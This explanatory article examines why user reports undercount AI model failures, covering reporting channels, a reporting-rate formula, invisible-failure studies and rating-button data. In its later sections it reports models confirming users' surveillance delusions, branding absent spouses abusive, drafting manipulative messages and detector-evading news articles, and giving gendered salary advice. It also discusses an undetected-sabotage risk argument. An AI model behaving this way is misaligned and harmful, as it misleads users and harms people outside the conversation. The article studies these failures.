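# Underreporting and selection bias in user reports of AI model problems

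## What has to happen before a user report exists

People who use AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, encounter wrong answers, strange behaviour and sometimes real harm. A user report is any countable sign from a user or an affected person that a model did something wrong, such as a thumbs-down, a feedback form, a public post or a complaint to a regulator. Developers, researchers and journalists use these reports to judge which problems a model has and how common they are. The reports are an imperfect sample for both purposes, because people report only a fraction of the problems they encounter (underreporting) and report some kinds of problem far more readily than others (selection bias).

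### Where reports go and who can count them

The easiest way to report a problem is to click the thumbs-down button under an answer. Typing a feedback command into a coding assistant takes a little more work, and emailing the company takes more still. All of these reports go to the developer, and only the developer can count them and knows how many conversations to divide the total by. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists thumbs-down reactions, emails and social media posts as ways in which staff often learn of very strange behaviour in released models. Anthropic's employees also report problems, through the same button and through internal chat channels, and they are especially inclined to do so in their first few days with a new model.

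Developers also keep channels for people who want a specific flaw fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of these channels, found that they range from highly structured forms to open-ended inboxes. Even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out where to send a report. The forms ask for different information, and they sort harms into different categories. As a result, reporting a flaw to one developer does little to speed up a report to the next, and nobody can simply add two companies' counts together.

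Anyone can report a problem on forums and social media, but nobody keeps a total of these reports. Platforms count likes and reposts, which measure a post's audience, so a screenshot reposted a thousand times still shows only one occurrence of a problem.

Fewer complaints reach authorities than the amount of recent legislation might suggest, because most of the new laws put the duty to report on companies. China is a partial exception, since a regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to give users a channel for reporting problems (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, but doesn't require those bodies to pool or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of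 the largest developers and very grave events, again without public disclosure. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended an easily accessible system through which the public could report to an independent body. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the question of how people with little technical knowledge could use such a system as unsolved.

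Some problems become press stories, and incident databases collect those. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the best known are compiled. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers, mostly news articles they came across in their ordinary reading, and human editors sort them into incidents. It held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (about 84%) came from 123 named contributors, so most of its raw material depends on what those people read and thought worth submitting. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its software processes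 articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can record a death in March and the lawsuit over it in June as two events.

Records from this last channel often lack the user's own account. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public repositories. Every incident was recorded through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none of the records contained a child's own account.

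### The chain behind a report

Whatever the channel, a user reports a problem only after noticing it, tracing it to the model, judging it to be bad, deciding it is worth the effort of reporting and finding a way to report it. Somebody at the other end must then count the report. If any of these steps fails, the data will not include that occurrence.

A father who asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his daughter may get a plausible dose that is 50% too high. He will notice the error only if he checks the packet or a pharmacist corrects him. If the girl is sick that night, he has to suspect the dose rather than the fever, and then the chatbot rather than his own measuring. He may decide that he was foolish to ask. If he is angry enough to complain, he has to find out who to complain to. If he sends his complaint as a support email asking for a refund, it may never be recorded as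 a medical error.

Sociologists of law described most of this chain long before chatbots. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces what happens to injuries before any court or official sees them, starting from the "unperceived injurious experience" and following it through three changes. Naming is recognizing that an experience has been injurious. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance, because the person now holds someone else at fault and believes that something might be done about it. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. The paper's example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They could not make a claim until they saw their condition as a problem and held the employer or the manufacturer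 responsible for it.

Felstiner and colleagues held that most attrition happens early, when people never perceive an experience as an injury or when they mention a grievance only to friends. They thought naming may be the critical step, though it is hard to study. They also pointed out that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. A user who blames a bad answer on their own badly written question fits that description fairly well.

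A better reporting form would do little to prevent the early losses. Reformers in the 1970s tried to equalise access to justice by waiving court costs and creating small claims courts. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that these measures would mainly help people who had already turned their experiences into disputes, and might even widen the inequality. A more prominent feedback button has the same limitation, since only someone who has noticed a problem will press it.

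The rate at which people report a problem can also change. After a woman described on Chicago television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. The programme had made them more willing to speak up about things that had already happened to them.

The 1980 account fits AI models imperfectly. In that account, people who make a claim ask for a remedy, which users who click thumbs-down usually don't. A complaint made only to friends took a dispute no further, but one posted online is a user report that anyone can count. The later steps are probably easier now than they were for a shipyard worker. There is no similar reason for the early steps to be easier, because a fluent wrong answer looks just like a fluent right one.

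Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel for incident databases. It has six filters, two of which have no counterpart in naming, blaming and claiming. Somebody must create a record of the harm, and the record must survive, so a report may be lost if the user deletes the chat. The report must also fit the database's definition of an incident. They write that the biases at the different filters multiply.

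### The expected number of reports

That last remark can be made exact. Choose one kind of problem and one period, and count reposts of the same occurrence once. Then

expected count = N[p r + (1 − p) f]

N is the number of conversations, and the prevalence p is the share of them in which the problem occurs, so N p conversations contain it. The reporting rate r is the share of those occurrences that lead to a report. The other N(1 − p) conversations do not contain the problem, and f is the chance that one of them is reported as if it did. The formula gives the average number of reports. This average is the same even if reports arrive in bunches, but the actual count then tends to fall further from it.

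The reporting rate is itself a product, with one factor for each link after the first:

r = P(notices, given that it occurred) × P(traces it to the model, given that they noticed) × P(thinks it bad, given the steps before) × P(finds it worth the effort, given the steps before) × P(reaches a channel, given the steps before) × P(somebody counts it, given the steps before)

Each factor is conditional on all the steps before it, so the product does not assume that the steps are independent. Fitzgerald and Dickins objected to the sociologists' account in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a reply in the same journal issue, arguing that the stages are indistinct. The objection has some merit, because some people think an answer is bad before they have worked out where the fault lies. But swapping two steps changes only the individual factors, not r. Even if every step is moderately likely,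 r can be small. For example, if there are six factors and each is one half, r is 1 in 64.

Suppose users have 10 million conversations with a model that has two problems, and no one files a false report of either. The first problem is an absurd answer, the kind people photograph. It occurs once in 100,000 conversations, or 100 times in total, and users report one in 5 occurrences, which produces 20 reports. The second is a plausible but wrong drug dose. It occurs once in 1,000 conversations, or 10,000 times in total, and users report one in 10,000 occurrences, which produces 1 report. The wrong dose is 100 times as common as the absurd answer but gets one-twentieth as many reports.

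The reporting rates in this example are invented, as is the following way of splitting them into factors, but the split shows how easily such a gap can arise.

| Link | Absurd answer | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Notices it | 1 | 0.01 |
| Traces it to the model | 1 | 0.2 |
| Thinks it bad | 0.8 | 1 |
| Finds it worth the effort | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reaches a channel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody counts it | 1 | 1 |
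| Reporting rate r | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Occurrences | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected reports | 20 | 1 |

Everyone who notices a wrong dose thinks it is bad, while a few of the people who get an absurd answer are only amused. This difference has almost no effect compared with the one in the first row. If the developer made its feedback form so easy to find that everyone who wanted a channel reached one, the expected counts would double to 40 and 2, but the ratio would stay at twenty to one. With the original form, ten times as many conversations would give 200 and 10, and the larger counts would make people more confident in the same misleading ratio.

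If the only problem were underreporting, with users reporting every kind of problem one time in a thousand, the counts would be far too low. A developer could still use them to rank its problems, and could correct the totals with one decent estimate of r. Selection bias arises when reporting rates differ between kinds of problem. In the table the two rates differ by a factor of 2,000, so no single multiplier can correct both columns. A team that worked through its complaints in order of volume would fix the absurd answer first.

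False reports can hide a real problem when it is rare or seldom reported. If one in a million users who get a correct dose from the model reports it as wrong, perhaps because a relative remembered a different figure, ten million conversations will produce about ten false reports alongside the single true one. An analyst who read all eleven might reasonably conclude that the model gave correct doses and the users were confused.

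Real values of r are hard to obtain because the reports contain only the numerator. Felstiner and colleagues noted the same difficulty with naming and gave a hypothetical example in which the rate can be calculated. If 30% of people exposed to a given dose of radiation develop cancer and only 10% of the group know that they are sick, then a third of the sick have completed the first step, naming. For this calculation, the 30% figure must come from a source other than the patients' complaints.

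Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. They combined percentages published by OpenAI with outside usage figures and arrived at about 2.4 million for 2024. The AI Incident Database had two matching cases for that year, both suicides. Most of the conversations left nothing that a newspaper could have reported. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot and assumes that a share of users published in October 2025 held from the start of 2024. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would have recorded only one case in 12,000.

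Reporting rates can be high. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Those collisions are physical events in an industry with several overlapping systems for reporting them, whereas a wrong sentence in a private chat has neither advantage.

Underreporting matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. As part of the evidence, a developer may offer a track record argument: wide use of a deployed model has produced few reports of trouble, so the model, or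 its successor, behaves well. Anthropic argues partly in this way in its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It says that earlier models were used so widely that if any of them had been consistently pursuing goals at odds with its developers' intentions, warning signs would probably have appeared, and the company had seen none. It adds that it would expect to learn of a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents from the users they affected, which amounts to claiming that r in the formula is large for such incidents. This is believable for a deleted company database, which the owner will notice within the hour. It is much less believable for a subtle program flaw that looks like an ordinary programmer's mistake, where the first two factors may both be tiny. Anthropic grants that the absence of warning signs would not be sufficient evidence about a model that acted only in ways that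 stay unnoticed for months, and it also rests its case on monitoring and testing. A safety case that relies on the absence of reports needs an estimate of r, drawn from evidence other than the reports, for the particular failure it claims to exclude.

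## How many failures draw any sign of complaint

Researchers can find unreported failures by searching the conversations themselves. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) searched 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's users got free access to the chatbot in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. Potts and Sudhof found failures in 62,557 of the conversations. In 12% of these, the failures were visible, meaning that the user gave some overt sign that something was wrong, such as correcting the answer or swearing at it. Another 9% had both visible and invisible failures. In the remaining 79%, the failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of trouble in the conversation.

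There were too many conversations to read by hand, so the authors used model judges, which are language models that read conversations and mark those in which something went wrong. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a companion study by the same two authors, describes the procedure. First, three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately tagged each conversation with signals of quality, such as a factual error or an abandoned request. The models had developed the tagging rules with guidance from the authors. One of the Anthropic models then used the tags to decide whether the conversation contained a failure, what type it was, and whether the user had shown any sign of it.

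### Types of invisible failure

Potts and Sudhof distinguish eight types, and a conversation can fall under several. In the table below, the examples for the confidence trap and the contradiction unravel come from a single WildChat conversation about murder statistics. The others are hypothetical.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with too much certainty, and the user accepts it | Asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, ChatGPT named Baltimore |
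| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | A few questions later ChatGPT put Chicago first, with 492 homicides to Baltimore's 348 |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is plausible but serves a different goal | A user who wants to cancel a subscription gets instructions for pausing it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the original request | A request for a 50-word product description turns into advice on branding |
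| Death spiral | The user keeps asking, and the output hardly changes | A user asks four times for a simpler recipe and gets nearly the same one |
| Walkaway | The user stops writing with the goal unmet | A user with a broken printer gets a generic checklist and never writes again |
| Partial recovery | The model fixes part of the problem | The second attempt at a spreadsheet formula runs but ignores half the columns |
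| Mystery failure | The goal is unmet and no other type explains why | A retirement speech is unusable, but the judge cannot point to a fault |

In the paper's first version, drift and the confidence trap were each more common than all the visible failures together.

Visible and invisible failures also differed in their causes. For the first version, another model judge classified about 1,000 of the failures by whether ChatGPT lacked the ability to do the task or handled the exchange badly. It attributed 20% of the visible failures mainly to a lack of ability, compared with 1% to 5% for most of the invisible types. The most common fault overall, present in 79% of the failures, was answering when ChatGPT should have asked what the user meant. For example, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for running the first meeting of a school's professional learning group. ChatGPT wrote generic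 directions that exceeded the limit, without asking which subject or grade the group taught.

If the judge was right, selection bias begins before anyone reaches a feedback form. A developer who studied only conversations that contain complaints would overestimate how often the model could not do a task and underestimate how often it guessed at what the user wanted.

### How well the 79% holds up

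The number of failures depends heavily on what the judges count as one. In the first version, a single model judge applied a narrower test, whether the reply failed to do what the user had asked, and found failures in 18% of 168,563 WildChat conversations. In the current version, the figure is 63% of the sample. Both samples came from the same collection and period, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT failed.

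The invisible share hardly moved between versions, from 78% to 79%, but this stability is better explained by WildChat's many short conversations than by robustness. Most consist of one question and one answer (63.5% in the first version's sample). Someone who asks one question and leaves has almost no opportunity to react, so nearly any failure the judges find there will count as invisible. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, the invisible share falls to about 50%. This is consistent with the overall share if roughly 58% of all failures occurred in single-question conversations and all of those counted as invisible. For a product that people use in long exchanges, 50% is the better starting figure.

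There are also no independent human labels to check the judge's labels against. For the first version, each author read 100 conversations, but with the judge's analysis alongside, which makes agreement easy. Other models repeated the labeling on 2,000 conversations and got broadly similar results, but they can all still be wrong about individual conversations. In the conversation about murder statistics, the judge recorded that ChatGPT had named Baltimore "with no hedging", although ChatGPT warned in its next sentence that crime statistics vary with source and method.

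The walkaway is the hardest type to defend because most of the evidence is the user's silence. The judges' agreement on walkaways was 0.81 on the kappa scale (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) when they worked from the first-stage tags, but only 0.16 when they worked from the conversations themselves. A user who stops typing may have given up or may have got what they came for. Walkaways made up only 5.9% of failures in the first version, so removing them all would change little. But the same doubt applies to the other types, since a person who asked for 50 words and got 100 may not mind. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the labels record the judge's opinion and their own, not the user's satisfaction.

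If half of the invisible failures were false alarms and all the visible and mixed ones were real, the invisible share would drop from 79% to 65%. If three-quarters were false alarms, it would drop to 48%. In the longer conversations, where the share starts at 50%, it would drop to 33% and 20% under the same two assumptions. Even with a lot of judging error, many failures would still pass without comment, but the share could be well below four in five.

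Model judges can also err in the opposite direction. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that all 26 models tested overrated replies that real users had reacted badly to. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that a judge often failed to prefer the reply that fixed a real user's complaint.

Sudhof lists only a company, Bigspin AI, as an affiliation, and Potts lists both Bigspin AI and Stanford University. They present their list of types as a key component of failure monitoring for product developers, so a finding that complaints miss most failures may benefit the company commercially. They have published their code and data, so sceptics can check the tags.

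The chatbot in these conversations is also old. To see whether the types of failure persist, Potts and Sudhof ran 2,000 prompts again with newer models. This can show whether a newer model still misreads requests or bluffs, but not what share of failures today's users would react to, because no users received the new replies. In the first version, a model judge estimated that 94% of the failures would probably persist with a more capable model, but that is one model's forecast about others. If better models mainly eliminate failures of ability, they'll eliminate visible failures faster than invisible ones, and the share of failures that draw no sign of complaint will rise. Users may meanwhile have learned to push back more often, which would lower that share.

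### Skilled users and everyone else

The companion study covers a longer period and gives some idea of which users react to failures. Potts and Sudhof sampled 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, about 27,000 in total, and used a model to grade the user's skill with AI in each one, from minimal to high. For the main analysis they removed two odd clusters, which left 20,969 conversations. One cluster came from a game's group chat in which someone was apparently running a bot on the free service. The other consisted of 4,335 conversations that used a viral prompt for an image generator, and the prompt seems to have worked badly. It circulated during the period of the larger study, so it may have inflated the failure count there as well.

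Of the conversations with highly skilled users, 64% contained a failure, against 24% for the least skilled. Among the skilled users' failures 59% were visible and 22% invisible, while for the least skilled the figures were 12% and 86%. It follows that 100 conversations with each group would yield roughly these numbers:

| Per 100 conversations | Highly skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
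| Any failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible failure | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible failure | 14 | 21 |

By the judges' count, the model failed skilled users less than three times as often as unskilled ones. Counting only the visible failures would raise that ratio to 13. Unskilled users had more of the failures that nobody mentioned.

Skilled users met more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. Only 36% of skilled users' conversations were free of failure, compared with 76% for the least skilled, but greater skill was associated with more success once the authors adjusted for task complexity and conversation length.

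Part of the link between skill and visible failure is circular. The judge graded skill from the conversation itself, treating refining a request as a sign of skill and passively accepting an answer as a sign of low skill. Objecting to a bad answer therefore makes the failure visible and also tends to raise the user's grade. Each grade also describes a single conversation, so the same person could be graded highly skilled at work and minimally skilled at home.

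Complaints come disproportionately from people who are deep in a long exchange and used to arguing with the model, and from some kinds of work. In the larger study, software development stood out for its visible failures. A developer that fixes what these people object to will improve the product for them, but may learn very little about people who ask one question and believe the answer.

### Who uses the rating buttons

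WildChat contains only conversations. If a user left the chat without complaining and then posted a screenshot of the failure, the judges would have marked the failure as invisible. The invisible share therefore doesn't measure how many failures go unreported, and reports have to be counted separately.

Users rarely give explicit ratings at the companies that have published figures. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. At Tencent, Hong and colleagues found 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. These users had opted into a programme for improving the service, so they may well give more feedback than the average user.

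Both groups of researchers also counted the reactions people typed. The Tencent sessions contained 199 complaints, 187 dismissals of the assistant's answer, and 10,337 cases in which the user repeated a question. Even if every dislike accompanied a complaint, two-thirds of the complaints would have had no dislike. In the Google logs, a language model classified about 7% of turns as negative in tone and 1% as positive, so roughly 2,900 turns expressed some feeling about the previous answer. Only 32 of those, about one in 90, also had a thumbs rating. Most of the rated turns had no detectable feeling in the next message, so the ratings and the typed remarks captured largely different events.

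Typed remarks and ratings also give opposite impressions of quality. In the Google logs, negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by seven to one, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise reports that praise is rare in the public collections WildChat and LMSYS. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of ratings of Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Nam and colleagues suggest that typed remarks skew negative because users may need to correct a model to get a better answer but usually don't need to compliment it. That reason does not apply to a thumbs-down. The comparison is loose because the products and users also differ, but it shows that the balance of good and bad feedback depends on the channel as well as the model.

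There is less evidence on how raters differ from other people. *Who's in Charge?* describes those who rate Claude as a self-selected group and warns against comparing rates in their conversations with rates in general traffic. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, aiming for people who had submitted feedback. Of the respondents, 63% were men, and more than three-quarters were between 18 and 34. The survey recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, which explains some of that profile. Feedback also depends on what people are using the model for. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying an answer, which a company might treat as a sign of approval. People often copy factual answers they like, but they rarely copy anything from casual chat, even when they enjoy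 it.

The most common assumption about raters is that only delighted or annoyed users respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this pattern in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough estimates in advance of how often satisfied users click and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up. Without good estimates of these, the corrected results were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. The feedback was artificial, so these figures don't describe any actual product.

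### Where a complaint in the chat goes

When a user complains to a model by typing "no, that's wrong", the model may apologise and try again, but the message does not by itself alert the developer's staff. It is stored in a log with millions of others and becomes a user report only if somebody searches for it. The Google team had to run a language model over its logs to find the negative remarks, and the Tencent team used a set of rules and then another model. Outsiders could search WildChat for complaints because its users had agreed to publication, which users do not do in ordinary conversations with a commercial chatbot.

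Users have little reason to pursue a complaint with the assistant. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the interactions ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint. Nam and colleagues found that developers who wrote more negative messages were slightly less likely to return in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15). A drop in complaints could partly reflect these developers leaving.

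*Who's in Charge?* explains that Anthropic keeps Claude conversations that users have rated for longer than ordinary ones, which are subject to retention limits. If a user types a complaint but never clicks thumbs-down, the conversation may therefore be deleted before researchers can study it.

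## Harms the affected person does not recognise

A user who asks for 50 words and gets 100 can see the mistake and decide whether to complain, but some harms are invisible to the person affected. Before drawing conclusions from a low count of reports, an analyst should check whether the people a failure harmed could have recognised the harm.

People harmed by a model may not report it because they do not notice the problem or do not trace it to the model. Someone who has picked up a false belief from a chatbot thinks it is true. Dependence on a chatbot can build up over months without any single conversation seeming harmful. Discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the answers that many people received. Some harms also fall on people who never saw the conversation, such as a husband whose wife asks a chatbot whether he is a narcissist.

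### False beliefs and regretted messages

The most detailed evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. Its four authors, two of them at Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

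The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might nudge her into ranking economic needs above the forest, although she cares more about the forest. Or, short of time, she might let it write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly graded each conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also graded four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including dependence on Claude and emotional attachment to it. Where the potential was moderate or severe, they looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the person expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

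Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded those. The table combines the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study with the paper's figures for harm that left visible signs.

| Type of harm | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
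| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments left to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions left to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In the last row, the signs of harm outnumber the severe cases because they also include moderate cases. The rates are low, but the researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Potential for harm was also concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

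The false beliefs usually began as the user's own suspicion, which Claude then agreed with. In one group of severe cases, people who thought they were under surveillance asked questions like "am I crazy?", and Claude treated technical glitches and social media activity as proof of a conspiracy, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Some users who adopted such beliefs ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most continued to hold the beliefs.

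By contrast, many users who had sent Claude-drafted messages to ex-partners, family members or people they were dating soon told Claude that they regretted it or that the message hadn't sounded like them. The researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

### How users rated these conversations

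To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers applied the same grading to a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three types of harm.

Where the harm had visibly happened, users who had adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The thumbs-up rate was much lower than the baseline among users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and these users often regretted what they had done.

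Both groups had the same rating button on the same product, chose to rate, and knew that the advice came from Claude, but only one group knew that something had gone wrong. A woman who sends her ex-partner a message drafted by Claude may find that he has blocked her, and can see on rereading it that the message does not sound like her. A man who now believes that his colleagues are spying on him gets no such correction, and believes that Claude helped him uncover the truth. Only the group that recognised the harm rated its conversations badly, so harm alone was not enough to lower a rating.

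Users with newly adopted false beliefs rate their conversations above the baseline, so these conversations make up a smaller share of the thumbs-down than of the thumbs-up. A developer who looks for problems among the thumbs-down will therefore under-sample them, and reading more complaints would not correct this.

The contrast is confounded, however, because the classifier identified harmful actions partly by the user's regret and false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Users who have just expressed regret can be expected to give low ratings. The comparison is still good evidence that ratings depend on whether users recognise the harm, but it cannot show what proportion of people who act on bad advice ever recognise that it was bad. The two kinds of harm also differ in other ways, since an embarrassing message is smaller and more definite than a conspiracy theory.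 Ratings were low for distorted value judgments too, but the researchers never found a confirmed example to check that classifier against, so this result deserves little weight.

The finding about potential harm is weaker than the one about actual harm, for reasons the researchers do not discuss. Their grading instructions say to grade a case as less severe if the user pushes back, and describe severe cases as ones in which the user rarely objects. People who accept the model's answers probably also click thumbs-up more often, so this definition of severity may account for some of the high ratings.

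The other reason is that conversations with potential for harm became more common while users' ratings were rising. The share of thumbs-up went from roughly three-quarters in late 2024 to about 84% a year later, so these conversations come disproportionately from months in which users gave higher ratings overall. That alone could lift their average up to four points above the baseline. The timing cannot explain the low ratings for regretted actions, because those also became more common over the period.

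The researchers also caution that each rating applies to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users might like being told they are right, or they might like long personal conversations, where such answers are more common. But the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so a simple difference between coding and relationship advice is unlikely to explain it.

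They also acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes. To test the main ones, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, where a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so for every grade except "severe". The initial screening also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would make the true rates slightly higher than the published rates.

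The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the 14 months covered, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharper rise. The researchers do not attribute the rise to these models, partly because it was gradual, over several months, rather than a jump at the release. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects.

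The mix of people who give feedback may have changed as well. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 have potential for harm and 300 are complaints about bad code. If a better model eliminates 200 of the coding complaints and nothing else changes, the share with potential for harm rises from 3% to 3.75%. The researchers list this kind of shift as a possible cause. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude. The sample cannot separate these explanations from a real change in how Claude behaves.

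Training models on ratings like these may reward conversations that mislead people. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to steer a chatbot's training. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and used Anthropic's standard preference model to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to encourage disempowerment as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore didn't favour such answers, as people who rate Claude appear to, but it didn't select against them either.

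### Dependence that builds up slowly

Dependence is hard to find even with access to the transcripts. Anthropic graded about 1 in 2,500 conversations as showing signs of severe dependence, and about 1 in 1,200 as showing signs of severe emotional attachment. In one group of severe cases, people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, in conversations of 40 to 300 or more exchanges.

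Every answer in such a conversation can be sensible, as "Eat first" usually is. People click thumbs-down on bad answers, but someone who gradually loses the habit of planning their own morning may never receive a bad answer to report. The researchers could also miss this kind of harm because they saw each conversation in isolation and could not track anyone's reliance from month to month. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

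Some people do recognise what is happening to them. In one group of moderate cases, where users described Claude as their only outlet, about half called the pattern a problem but carried on. Recognising the problem is the first step towards reporting it, but these users had a strong reason not to go further, since a complaint might lead to the loss of something they relied on.

Dependent users objected to interruptions. They worried about message limits and losing their conversations, and some became distressed when they could not reach Claude. Any reports they filed would probably concern message limits. A developer who took these complaints at face value might conclude that its most dependent users needed more access to the product.

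### People who were not in the conversation

Many of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* were about someone other than the user. In conversations that could have led users to false beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. When users left value judgments to Claude, the judgments were most often about the character or conduct of someone in their lives. These rankings come from summaries that a Claude model wrote and classified, and the researchers warn that such summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. In the summaries, Claude told people that their spouses were manipulative or abusive after hearing one side of a quarrel, and described colleagues as "toxic" or "vultures". Users then confronted their partners, planned separations or resigned from their jobs.

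Some of the spouses may well have been abusive, and neither Claude nor the classifier could tell from one person's account. But when the verdict was wrong, the misjudged spouse had almost no way to report it. A husband may notice that his wife has grown cold and that her messages no longer sound like her, but he has to guess that she consulted a chatbot before he can complain about it. He has no transcript, and only she can press the thumbs-down button, which she has little reason to do if Claude took her side.

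The people who receive Claude's writing are in a similar position. In one group of severe cases, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and advised on how long to wait before sending them, sometimes with tactics for manipulating the recipient. When messages like these went badly, the senders told Claude they were sorry, but the recipients do not appear in the data. In another group, of about 50 cases, users had Claude write complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, and asked for text that AI-detection software would not catch. A reader misled by one of these articles would blame the website, if they blamed anyone.

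When a model's advice harms someone other than the user, the ratings still come from the user. A high approval rate for relationship advice may show only that users like the advice, and it doesn't measure how the advice affects their partners.

### Unequal advice

Discrimination differs from the other cases because the affected person may understand the advice correctly and still have no way to see the harm. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested whether chatbots advise women and men differently about negotiating for a job. The researchers sent language models 86,000 separate queries describing candidates with the same qualifications and changed the candidate's gender.

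The larger of the two experiments used 20,000 queries for each of four models, with gender signalled only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher target salaries for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When ranking 25 things a candidate might negotiate for, the models gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher priority for men. In the smaller experiment, which used open-ended questions, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

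A woman who asks one of these models for help sees only the salary figure it gives her. The advice is plausible, and asking for childcare support may be a good idea. To recognise the harm, she would need to see the answer that a man with her qualifications received.

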